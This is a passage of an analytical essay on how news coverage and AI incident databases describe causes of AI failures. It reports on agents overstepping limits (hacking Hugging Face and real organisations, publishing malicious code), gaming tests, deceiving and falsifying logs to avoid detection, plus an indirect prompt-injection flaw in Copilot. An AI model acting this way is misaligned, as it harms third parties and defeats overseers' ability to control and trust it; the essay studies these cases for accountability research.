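The essay argues that the Journal had a better story but didn't lead with it. OpenAI had acknowledged in April that GPT-4o was too flattering, and Irwin's harmful conversations took place in May. The article also quoted a former OpenAI employee, Miles Brundage, who said that work on this risk was "being traded off against shipping new models". These facts support a headline about OpenAI's priorities much better than the chatbot's reply supports one about self-reflection. The article also shows that a reporter can use anthropomorphic framing and still investigate the company. The framing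 did its damage in the notification, which is all that many subscribers would have read.

The same month, NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". The apology came from xAI, and Engadget's headline credited it to the "Grok team". Apologising normally means accepting responsibility and promising to do better, and only xAI could change its review process or answer to Congress. The essay proposes "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise", which is a good correction because it keeps both the chatbot that posted and the company that apologised.

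The essay is less convincing when it claims that ChatGPT "doesn't have behavior", only outputs. Investigators need a word for what differs between a model that attacks in 60% of runs and one that attacks in 0.3%, and "behaviour" describes this without implying that the model feels remorse.

### "Going rogue"

In the summer of 2026, people argued over the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that was great for clickbait. Much of the argument came from people using the word in two senses. In the strong sense, a rogue system turns against its makers to pursue its own agenda, while in the weak sense it does something they didn't intend or allow.

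Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes two experts who disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue, though neither thought it had developed malicious goals. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it had "not gone rogue", because "it was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, called it "definitely rogue" in the sense that an instruction to solve a task had led to something clearly unintended.

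The evidence is against the strong sense of "rogue", because the agents' reasoning was mostly about how to pass a test, which was the goal OpenAI had given them. But the evidence supports the weak sense, and Hobbhahn was right that hacking another company was not an acceptable way to complete the task. Readers can't tell which sense a writer means from a headline with "rogue" in it, and they have learned the strong one from science fiction.

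Fortune and Scientific American both printed objections to the word "rogue" but still used it in headlines. On 7 August, Fortune published Ahmed's (2026) column *‘Going rogue’*, which questioned whether people should talk about faulty models in this way. Six weeks later it published Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Scientific American wrote that agents "went 'rogue' again" in the headline of Stokel-Walker's report, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, which quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on how the word can obscure human decisions. *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, suggests that such headlines persist because they attract views, some journalists don't know they are inaccurate, and writers pick up the developers' language.

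The Associated Press has tried to discourage the habit. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir announced a rule against language that attributes human characteristics to AI. According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, a later edition added an entry on "AI agent" that describes systems "designed to act autonomously" for a person or institution. The Columbia Journalism Review column reports that in September 2026 the agency told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to describe a system's function and performance, and to identify its makers and the people it might affect.

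The column's own analogy shows how difficult this is. The columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the Hugging Face agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, and says the child has pattern-recognition skills and "a ton of motivation". Navaroli intends the analogy to make "rogue" sound absurd, but it explains what a machine did by comparing it to a motivated person.

### Whether the agents did what people told them

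Ahmed quotes a stronger claim from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who told a BBC programme that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Seth was probably talking about Anthropic's own tests, disclosed on 30 July. Ahmed's column then turns to the UK AI Security Institute's incident, so readers could easily think the quotation applies to that incident too. Readers can check Seth's claim against the published descriptions of the instructions in three sets of tests.

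| Tests | What people told the agents | What some agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Get the flag. There is no internet access (which was false). No limits on where to look | Attacked real organisations. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on |
| UK AI Security Institute's | Get the flag and keep trying. Nothing about avoiding the open internet or deception, but some faulty prompts banned a network | Invented people to push malicious code. Mythos 5 attacked the banned route in 7 of 10 runs with a faulty prompt |
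| OpenAI's | Get the flag using only the intended flaw. Any other approach will fail | Broke into Hugging Face |

Seth's claim fits Anthropic's tests best, because the prompts didn't forbid what the models did. When he spoke, Anthropic was also still describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure. But "exactly" is wrong even for those tests, because nobody told Mythos 5 to publish a malicious package, and its reasoning had at first ruled out doing so on the real internet.

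The claim is wrong about the institute's test, where Stokel-Walker reports that some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. It is most clearly wrong about OpenAI's test, where the agents broke an explicit rule.

Higgins (2026) makes a related argument about later disclosures in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*. The article discusses OpenAI agents that got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, and calls such actions "unexpected—but not restricted". Higgins's evidence is a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a review of how agents use the internet during training and testing. The existence of a review doesn't show what OpenAI had told the agents they could do.

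Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," but asking it to hack one target isn't asking it to hack another. In all three sets of tests, people chose the goal, and the agents chose means that nobody had requested. Seth is still right that people made the decisions that let this happen, including removing safeguards and connecting the agents to networks they could misuse.

### Whether the language protects companies

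Critics of this language mostly worry that it shields the companies from blame. Ahmed argues that if the public believes agents act autonomously, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates". The Present Age essay calls chatbots "the fall guys". Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, adds a commercial motive, because a story about software escaping human control also advertises how powerful it is.

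The headlines above give these critics some support, since several leave out the company's decisions. OpenAI has used similar wording itself in the title *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which presents the models as the source of the harm. According to the page, OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models resorting to "misaligned strategies" had driven it. That conclusion is well supported but limited, and it shifts attention from OpenAI's servers and staff to the technology.

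Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fear that official investigators will adopt this language and neglect management's decisions. They list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. Those inquiries show that months of "rogue" headlines didn't stop officials from pursuing OpenAI, but the officials may still neglect management's decisions.

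A bigger problem for the shield theory is that companies often prefer not to describe AI as the actor. Amazon blamed "user error" rather than Kiro, xAI's lawyer blamed a bug rather than Grok's underlying model, and Anthropic at first blamed its harness and operations. Saying "our model attacked strangers" is damaging for a company that sells the model, so its lawyers may well prefer to blame configuration. A rule against treating AI as an actor would have helped Amazon's case.

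Companies can also avoid blame without mentioning a machine's intentions. Ahmed borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the researcher Kate Crawford, who described a "shell game" in which nobody knows whether the designer, the deployer, the client or the end user is responsible. All four are people or organisations. Crane and Railway had a similar disagreement about PocketOS, and more careful verbs wouldn't have settled it.

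Experiments would have to test whether describing AI systems as actors changes whom readers blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that companies might in extreme cases evade blame by attributing failures to their "agent", but says that researchers still need controlled studies of the effects of such framing.

### Goals and beliefs as predictions

Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends describing agents in human terms because this lets people predict what agents do. One could say that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face because training had conditioned them to take certain actions, or because they decided to work together towards their goals. Goedecke accepts that both explanations fit the facts, but argues that only the second leads anyone to expect what happened next, such as agents dividing into planners and workers, or some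 refusing to cooperate.

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the *intentional stance*. An observer can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent. The intentional stance is the third method. The observer works out what the thing ought to believe given its information and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Goedecke's example is the chess program Stockfish. Saying "It's trying to protect its king" explains a move better than describing the program's arithmetic, and it doesn't require believing that Stockfish is conscious. People take the same stance towards companies when they say that Amazon "wants" something.

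On this view, a statement about an agent's beliefs is useful if it predicts what the agent will do when the evidence changes, and resampling tests those predictions. Opus 4.7 seemed to believe that it had permission to attack. This description predicted its behavior, because the model touched the real site much less often once Anthropic added a notice denying permission. Mythos 5 wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but evidence that its target was real hardly changed its conduct. Saying that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real was therefore a poor description, however often the model repeated it.

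"Confessed" and "apologised" also do badly by this standard. A person's apology suggests that they will behave differently afterwards, but neither the Journal's notification nor NBC's headline gave any reason to expect that of a chatbot.

Goedecke goes further than Dennett's idea requires by recommending that people treat agents as broadly human-like. An agent can have something that works like a goal without having a person's loyalties, fears or common sense, so treating it as human-like leads to some bad predictions. About 1,200 agents used the main message board during the Hugging Face attack, and investigators found none that alerted a human. Among 1,200 employees, somebody would almost certainly have told a manager. Bode also quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on the agents' "clumsy behaviours that no human would choose", such as repeating steps they had already completed.

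Goedecke argues that calling agents human-like doesn't excuse the company that runs them. If a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, everyone would still hold OpenAI responsible, without anyone first having to prove that the interns lacked minds. The comparison is logical, though readers may not reason that way. A reporter can apply it by writing that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, and then that OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the same server in June and let the test continue.

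## How incident databases record causes

Researchers and regulators also search and count news stories about AI incidents as data. The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the largest public archives, held 4,743 reports of 962 incidents by March 2025, mostly from the press. Its founders were inspired by aviation's shared accident records. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that AI has no equivalent of the specialist teams who investigate air crashes. AIID editors therefore rarely know more about a cause than the journalists did.

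### From news story to record

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the procedure for AIID editors.

1. Someone submits a source, usually a news article, and an editor saves its full text as a *report*.
2. The editor looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the article joins it as a further report.
3. If there isn't, the editor checks that the article describes a specific event with actual harm or a near miss, and applies a but-for test: would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system?
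4. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then fills in who developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm and which systems played a part.

Editors apply the but-for test only to the AI. In the PocketOS case, the exposed token and Railway's immediate deletion would pass the same test, but the procedure doesn't require editors to check them. Every accepted record therefore presents AI as a cause, while other causes appear only if a source mentions them and the editor has room to include them. Atherton and McGregor do warn that "implicated" doesn't mean solely responsible.

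They also tell editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where facts are in dispute, and to leave out technical claims that the sources don't establish. This guards against false statements but not omissions. If no article mentions whether Cursor's approval prompts were on, a careful editor won't either.

The choice of source can also affect which cause a record names. The AIID based its PocketOS record entirely on news reports. Under the current guide, dated October 2026, editors starting a record should prefer a primary document, such as a company disclosure. Railway's blog post would qualify, and Crane's post on X would rank last. An editor who followed that order could replace a story about a reckless agent with a hosting company's account of its own conduct. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that institutions can be self-protective, and recommend combining institutional documents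 with independent journalism.

Since 2023 editors have also tagged companies' responses, which could in principle supply the missing technical detail. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports tagged this way, but 97% of them didn't meet the database's definition of an official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators. Others quoted companies that blamed a customer or supplier when a journalist asked. For example, after an algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

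### Developer, deployer and implicated systems

The AIID has four main fields for the parties and systems in an incident. The *developer* is whoever built, trained or supplied the AI technology. The *deployer*, roughly the operator, is whoever selected, operated or authorised it. The other two fields record the harmed parties and the *implicated systems*.

None of these fields is specifically for the scaffold. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic, which supplied the model, and Anysphere, which supplied the scaffold, would both count as developers. An editor could list Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor under implicated systems, along with the general class "AI coding assistants".

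Infrastructure can also be listed under implicated systems, because Atherton and McGregor define that field to include platforms and "relevant infrastructure". The field records what took part in an event, but not what went wrong. There is also no separate role for the company behind the infrastructure. Railway neither built the AI nor used it, so its platform might be listed as a system without the company being listed anywhere as a responsible party.

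The developer and deployer fields also can't separate causes when the same organisation is named in both, as it was in almost 45% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed. OpenAI would be both developer and deployer in the Hugging Face attack, so a researcher couldn't use those fields to distinguish the company's training of the models from its staff's decision to let the tests continue.

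### CSET, GMF and MIT

Outside groups have contributed more detailed coding schemes, which the AIID calls taxonomies. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three.

**CSETv1** comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is mainly about harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an event counts as AI harm only if coders can directly link the harm to the behaviour of an AI system. Coders record whether that link exists as "yes", "no" or "maybe".

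Coders also choose one of three levels of autonomy. At level 1 the system works without simultaneous human oversight, at level 2 a person watches and can override it in real time, and at level 3 a person decides whether to follow its suggestions. The choice can be hard. In the PocketOS incident, Crane was watching the screen, which suggests level 2, but he had no realistic chance of stopping a nine-second deletion he hadn't recognised, which suggests level 1.

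Other questions cover whether the event was a controlled test, because such tests are less likely to expose anyone to harm. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym runs to be controlled, and the harm occurred because they weren't. A coder who based the answer on the test's design would make the incident look safer than one who based it on what happened.

**GMF** (Goals, Methods, and Failures) is the only one of the three that deals mainly with technical causes. Coders record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure produced the harm. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential", and save the relevant passages and their reasoning. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups. The recorded cause was "distributional bias", but better information might have shown a more specific one, such as the instructions given to the people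 who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

GMF is poorly suited to harm that occurs without a technical failure. In the PocketOS case, Railway later maintained that its API had worked as designed. If so, the missing delay was a bad design decision rather than a malfunction, and GMF has no obvious category for it.

**The MIT causal taxonomy** has three questions, each with three possible answers:

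- Entity: human, AI or other.
- Intent: intentional, unintentional or other.
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment or other.

The "human" category covers the engineer who wrote a scaffold, the customer who left a token in a file and the employee who ignored an alert. An infrastructure fault would have to be recorded as "other" or attributed to whoever allowed it. Intent is also difficult to classify for agents. Mythos 5 deliberately published a malicious package while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated, so a reviewer could defend recording the harm as either intentional or unintentional.

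These schemes cover only part of the database. In 2024, 214 of its more than 750 incidents had CSET codes and 188 had GMF codes. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents, so it did not code the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. They also warn that schemes become outdated, since one that classified incidents by technology and predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

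### The OECD monitor and the engineers' categories

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. In 2025 it also published a common reporting framework, intended as a benchmark for different countries and industries. Sidhu and colleagues explain that in both, an incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of several listed harms.

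Those three words separate some causes, but they don't distinguish the model from the scaffold. "Development" covers both training a model and writing the software around it. "Use" covers the operator's choices. "Malfunction" doesn't cover a model that does what its training rewarded, or a storage service that deletes files as its designers intended. Ezell and colleagues add that the AIID and the OECD monitor both lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that an investigator would need.

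Engineers who study AI failures do use categories for scaffold and infrastructure. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the engine that runs the model, and operations. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents by the part of the system where the failure began: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration or integration. Generation is the model's part, and most of the others belong to the scaffold. Public databases could adopt similar categories, but their editors would seldom have the information to fill them in.

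### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for agents and worked out what evidence each kind of cause requires.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Evidence that helps identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | System prompts, scaffold logs, system documentation, records of changes |
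| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available to the agent | User prompts, outside text the agent read, tool permissions, tool errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action correctly | The model's reasoning, its outputs and actions, timestamps |

Records of the model's reasoning and actions help investigators identify all three kinds of cause, so losing these records harms an investigation most. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep settings such as the exact model version and random seed, and to give investigators access to the system so they can re-run an incident.

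In the invented bookkeeping case, the scaffold's lack of a confirmation step was a system factor. The agent's access to every folder was a contextual factor, listed in the framework as excessive tool access. The agent made an error of understanding when it judged by the name that "old_2019" was disposable. The categories can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a cause in whichever category best helps to identify a remedy.

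The framework is weaker on organisations. It draws on a scheme for aviation accidents that has separate levels for "organizational influences" and "unsafe supervision", but its own lists of factors have no equivalent of either. An investigator using only these lists could identify the faulty training, impossible tasks and missing safeguards behind the Hugging Face attack but miss the staff's decision in June to let the test continue. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are incomplete, and supervision would be the most useful addition.

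### What the public record of EchoLeak leaves undecided

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. Security researchers found that an attacker could get Copilot to disclose confidential information by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. This kind of attack is called *indirect prompt injection* because the instructions arrive in material the agent reads rather than from its user. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

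Ezell and colleagues could identify a factor of each kind from public information. Copilot's scaffold failed to filter the malicious email or block the disclosure, the inbox contained an attacker's hidden commands, and the model followed them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model mistook the commands for a request from its user or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

The right repair depends on this difference. If the model failed to distinguish who had written which text, Microsoft could mark the source of each passage more clearly. If it distinguished them but complied anyway, marking would do little, and the developer would have to change how the model responds to such commands. Investigators would need the email, the prompts built from it, the model's reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences. Without these, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's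 repair removed the underlying weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

Since a model's written reasoning can be unreliable, re-running Copilot with the source of the email clearly marked would be a more direct test.

Databases would differ on whether they include EchoLeak. Atherton and McGregor classify a demonstrated weakness that nobody has exploited as an *issue*, not an incident. A researcher who counted only AIID incidents would therefore miss a case that Ezell and colleagues use to explain how incidents happen.

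### One deletion under seven schemes

Suppose separate companies supplied the model, the scaffold and the storage in the bookkeeping case, and a newspaper reports it under the headline "AI deletes customers' tax records". The article explains that the agent could open every folder, nobody had to approve the deletion and no copy existed. Coders might then record the following.

| Scheme | Likely coding | What the coding leaves out |
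|---|---|---|
| AIID fields | Developers: the model and scaffold companies. Deployer: the bookkeeping firm. Harmed: its customers. Systems: the agent and perhaps the storage service | What each party did wrong, if anything |
| CSETv1 | Harm linked to the AI's behaviour: yes. Autonomy: level 1 | Whether somebody should have been supervising |
| GMF | Technology: a language model. Technical failure: "potential" at best | The broad access and the missing copy |
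| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | The firm, the scaffold and the storage |
| OECD definition | Harm to property through use or malfunction | Which component failed |
| Ezell and colleagues | System: no confirmation step. Contextual: access to every folder, no copy kept. Cognitive: judged a folder by its name | How much each factor mattered |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Probably an operational failure, because of the broad access | The model's decision to delete |

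The MIT scheme and the engineers' scheme differ most. A coder using the MIT scheme would likely attribute the event to "AI", while an engineer would probably classify the same event as an operational failure. Both would be correct, because the MIT coder records what acted and the engineer records what somebody in operations should have fixed.

A different headline could also change the MIT code. If the newspaper had written "Firm let AI loose on customers' tax records", a coder could reasonably have chosen "human". A later count of incidents caused by AI would then depend partly on whom or what journalists made the subject of their sentences.

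Ezell and colleagues' framework is the only one of the seven that records a cause at several levels, so it is the best for explaining this case. It still can't show which factor mattered most, because that would take a substitution test.

### Criticism from the database's own editors

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe four problems from years of running the AIID:

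- Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. An algorithm helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, and the consequences lasted for years.
- The same fault can harm many people in nearly the same way, so editors must decide whether to record one incident or thousands.
- Some harm falls on society as a whole, with no identifiable individual victim.
- Important facts may be missing or impossible to recover.

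They count causation among the facts that may be impossible to obtain, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. They also distinguish information that outsiders don't have from information that nobody has, such as logs that a company never kept or that somebody destroyed. They therefore expect gaps even under compulsory reporting.

"Unattainable" is too pessimistic for some agent incidents. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested possible causes by resampling Mythos 5's recorded attacks. They could do this because they had the transcripts and access to the model, which an editor working from newspaper articles lacks. GMF's "potential" label is therefore sensible, provided researchers keep it when they count the causes.

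### How often coders agree

If two people read the same account and record different causes, a count of those causes is unreliable. Two people independently annotated each CSET incident. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them. They attribute some of the remaining differences to the annotators' cultural and personal experiences.

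The highest agreement on causes comes from engineers working from technical records. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, repeat coding of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. *Compound AI System Reliability* reports 0.84, but only after the two coders worked to reconcile their differences. It also included only incidents with a documented root cause analysis, so somebody had found a cause before the coders began.

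Coders agreed less in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. In a random sample of 150 incidents classified by more than one coder, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. The paper treats findings that depend on those failure codes as provisional. One would expect this difference if reports describe harm more fully than causes. However, the three studies used different categories and incidents, so their figures don't measure the effect of better records.

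Coders can also agree without identifying the cause. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer and the author gave identical labels to all 20 incidents in a sample, which is a perfect kappa. Two of the incidents involved false legal advice or citations generated by AI. A model had invented the material, but both people chose the category for legal liability, which was the consequence. Anyone counting causes from those labels would miss two model failures.

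Twenty cases is also a small sample. If the two agreed on only 86% of all such incidents, they would still agree on all 20 cases in about 5% of samples that size.

### Inferring causes with language models

Language models can classify thousands of incidents, more than any team of people would have time to read. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues AI risks, uses one to classify reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID). For each incident, the project publishes the model's classifications, severity scores and list of possible causes. It also publishes a confidence level for the classification.

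A model that reads only news stories can repeat or combine their explanations, but it can't examine logs that no journalist saw. A classifier that relied on Smith's retelling of the PocketOS case would have good textual evidence of a separate decision to delete the backups, even though no such decision was made. High confidence in a classification may therefore reflect only how clear the story was.

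Researchers have compared some classifiers with human coders. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to code what organisations and others did in response to 1,060 incidents in a different database, AIAAIC. On a sample of 200, the model matched the human coding 87% of the time for the action and 79% for who took it. The human coders also agreed less about who acted (90%) than about what they did (93%). The test covered responses rather than causes, but it suggests that identifying who acted is harder than identifying what they did, even when the text describes the act.

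Another approach is to compare several models' classifications. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories or mark them as out of scope, and treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence. This method can expose ambiguous cases, but not an account that misled all three models in the same way.

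A better test would use incidents whose explanation later changed. Researchers could give a classifier only the coverage of Anthropic's July account of its test incidents, have it classify the causes, and compare the result with the September findings. If the classifier returned "operational failure" with high confidence, the researchers would know how much of its output came from the company's first explanation.

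Models may be more useful for clerical work. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for matching new reports to existing AIID incidents, which would help editors avoid recording the same event twice. Atherton and McGregor still require editors to open the source and check every important field themselves.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's database starts from a different question. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, the organisation collected cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, from three sources:

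- METR took 18 from its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. It had found more than 100 successful solutions that it judged to be cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
- An AI agent searched public documents and found 24 with enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post.
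- Companies taking part in METR's assessment supplied two anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. It then graded each incident on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the incidents within each tier, considering how hard the overreach would have been for a person to carry out and how hard the deception would have been to discover.

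METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion became less reassuring in July, when OpenAI's agents falsified some log entries during the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's staff failed to stop the tests even after a monitor had worked.

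These grades measure how serious an agent's behaviour was, not what caused it. METR included only cases where it judged that an agent had acted deliberately, so it would have excluded a deletion caused by a scaffold bug. Nobody can use the 44 incidents to estimate how often the model, rather than the scaffold or operator, is at fault.

Nobody can use them to rank companies either. Anthropic's system cards supplied 48% of the incidents, but this may only be because Anthropic published more detail than its competitors. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases. The grader, Opus 4.7, is another weakness because seven of the incidents came from its own system card. METR publishes its scoring rules and the individual scores, so other researchers could repeat the grading with a different model.

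The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an investigation of causes would need independent researchers who can run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they could also remove parts of that data and see what changed. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR expects companies to reserve it for the most serious cases.

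### Why counts by cause are not rates

Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of how much the technology is used. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives the example of flying, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody has a comparable total for the tasks that AI agents attempt. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites AI Index figures showing that AIID incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. If people used AI systems three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by almost half.

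The counts also depend on who collected the reports. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in AIID reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language coverage to be overrepresented. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that existing monitoring can't supply the real-world evidence needed on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

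Selective news coverage can make a less common cause of harm look like the most common one. Suppose that in one year agents are involved in 1,000 harmful incidents, of which 100 are mainly the model's fault and 900 are mainly due to permissions or infrastructure. If newspapers cover 20% of the model failures, because a misbehaving AI is more newsworthy, and 1% of the other incidents, a database that relies on those reports will record 20 model failures and 9 other incidents. Model failures will then make up 69% of its records, although they account for only 10% of all the incidents.

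Specialist collections have the opposite problem. Only 31 of the 150 failures (21%) in *Compound AI System Reliability* began in generation. But 97 came from the public records of open-source projects for building scaffolds, such as LangChain. People go to those projects to report scaffold bugs, so the low share doesn't show that models are rarely to blame.

Counting reports is even less reliable than counting incidents. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per AIID incident. The number of reports doesn't reliably measure even press attention, because a single prolific submitter often adds most of an incident's reports. One such submitter said they stopped when new articles added no new information or when they ran out of time.

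Some of the distortion comes from the AIID's rules. Editors normally exclude outages and degraded performance unless they caused a documented harm, so Anthropic's three server bugs would probably not qualify. A leak of employees' data from a company's AI programme would probably not qualify either if ordinary access controls were the cause. These limits are reasonable for a database of AI harm, but they leave many infrastructure failures out of any count of causes.

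Atherton and McGregor also usually don't count an event as a near miss if a built-in safeguard stopped it as designed. If a scaffold blocks 1,000 dangerous deletions and lets one through, the database will include only the one that got through. A researcher would need the blocked attempts to estimate how often the model attempts dangerous actions and how often the scaffold blocks them.

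## How descriptions of AI change blame and perceived risk

Misleading headlines and miscoded incidents do harm mostly by changing what people believe. Experiments have tested parts of this process, but many claims about it are still conjecture. A fatal crash in 2018 shows that one person can get the blame even when investigators find many causes.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

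The local police chief, Sylvia Moir, first pointed to Herzberg. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) reported the next day that Moir thought the crash would have been "difficult to avoid" in any driving mode because Herzberg had come out of the shadows, and that the driver, Vasquez, could have done little. But Moir wouldn't rule out charging Vasquez, which IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018) described as puzzling. Police later alleged that Vasquez had been streaming a television show and called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

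The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the driving system's log to show that the system detected Herzberg well before the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classed her as a vehicle |
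| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switched between "vehicle" and "other", discarding its record of her movement at each change |
| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second pause, without braking hard or alerting Vasquez |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

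Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber could check video of its drivers for distraction but rarely did.

Either the car or the driver could probably have prevented the death. The board found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, but Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. Based on the logged speeds, the car was roughly 50 metres away when its system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. If the system had predicted then that she would cross the car's lane, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on braking.

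The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against inattention, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The headline says the agency "faults" Uber and the driver, but the board states in its report that it doesn't assign fault or blame.

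Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, eight months before the board adopted its report, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a letter quoted by WAMC (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyer argued Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone.

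Prosecutors had specific evidence against Vasquez, so the case doesn't show that press coverage led to the prosecution. But someone who knew only the court outcome would have no reason to suspect that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before it hit her.

### Moral crumple zones

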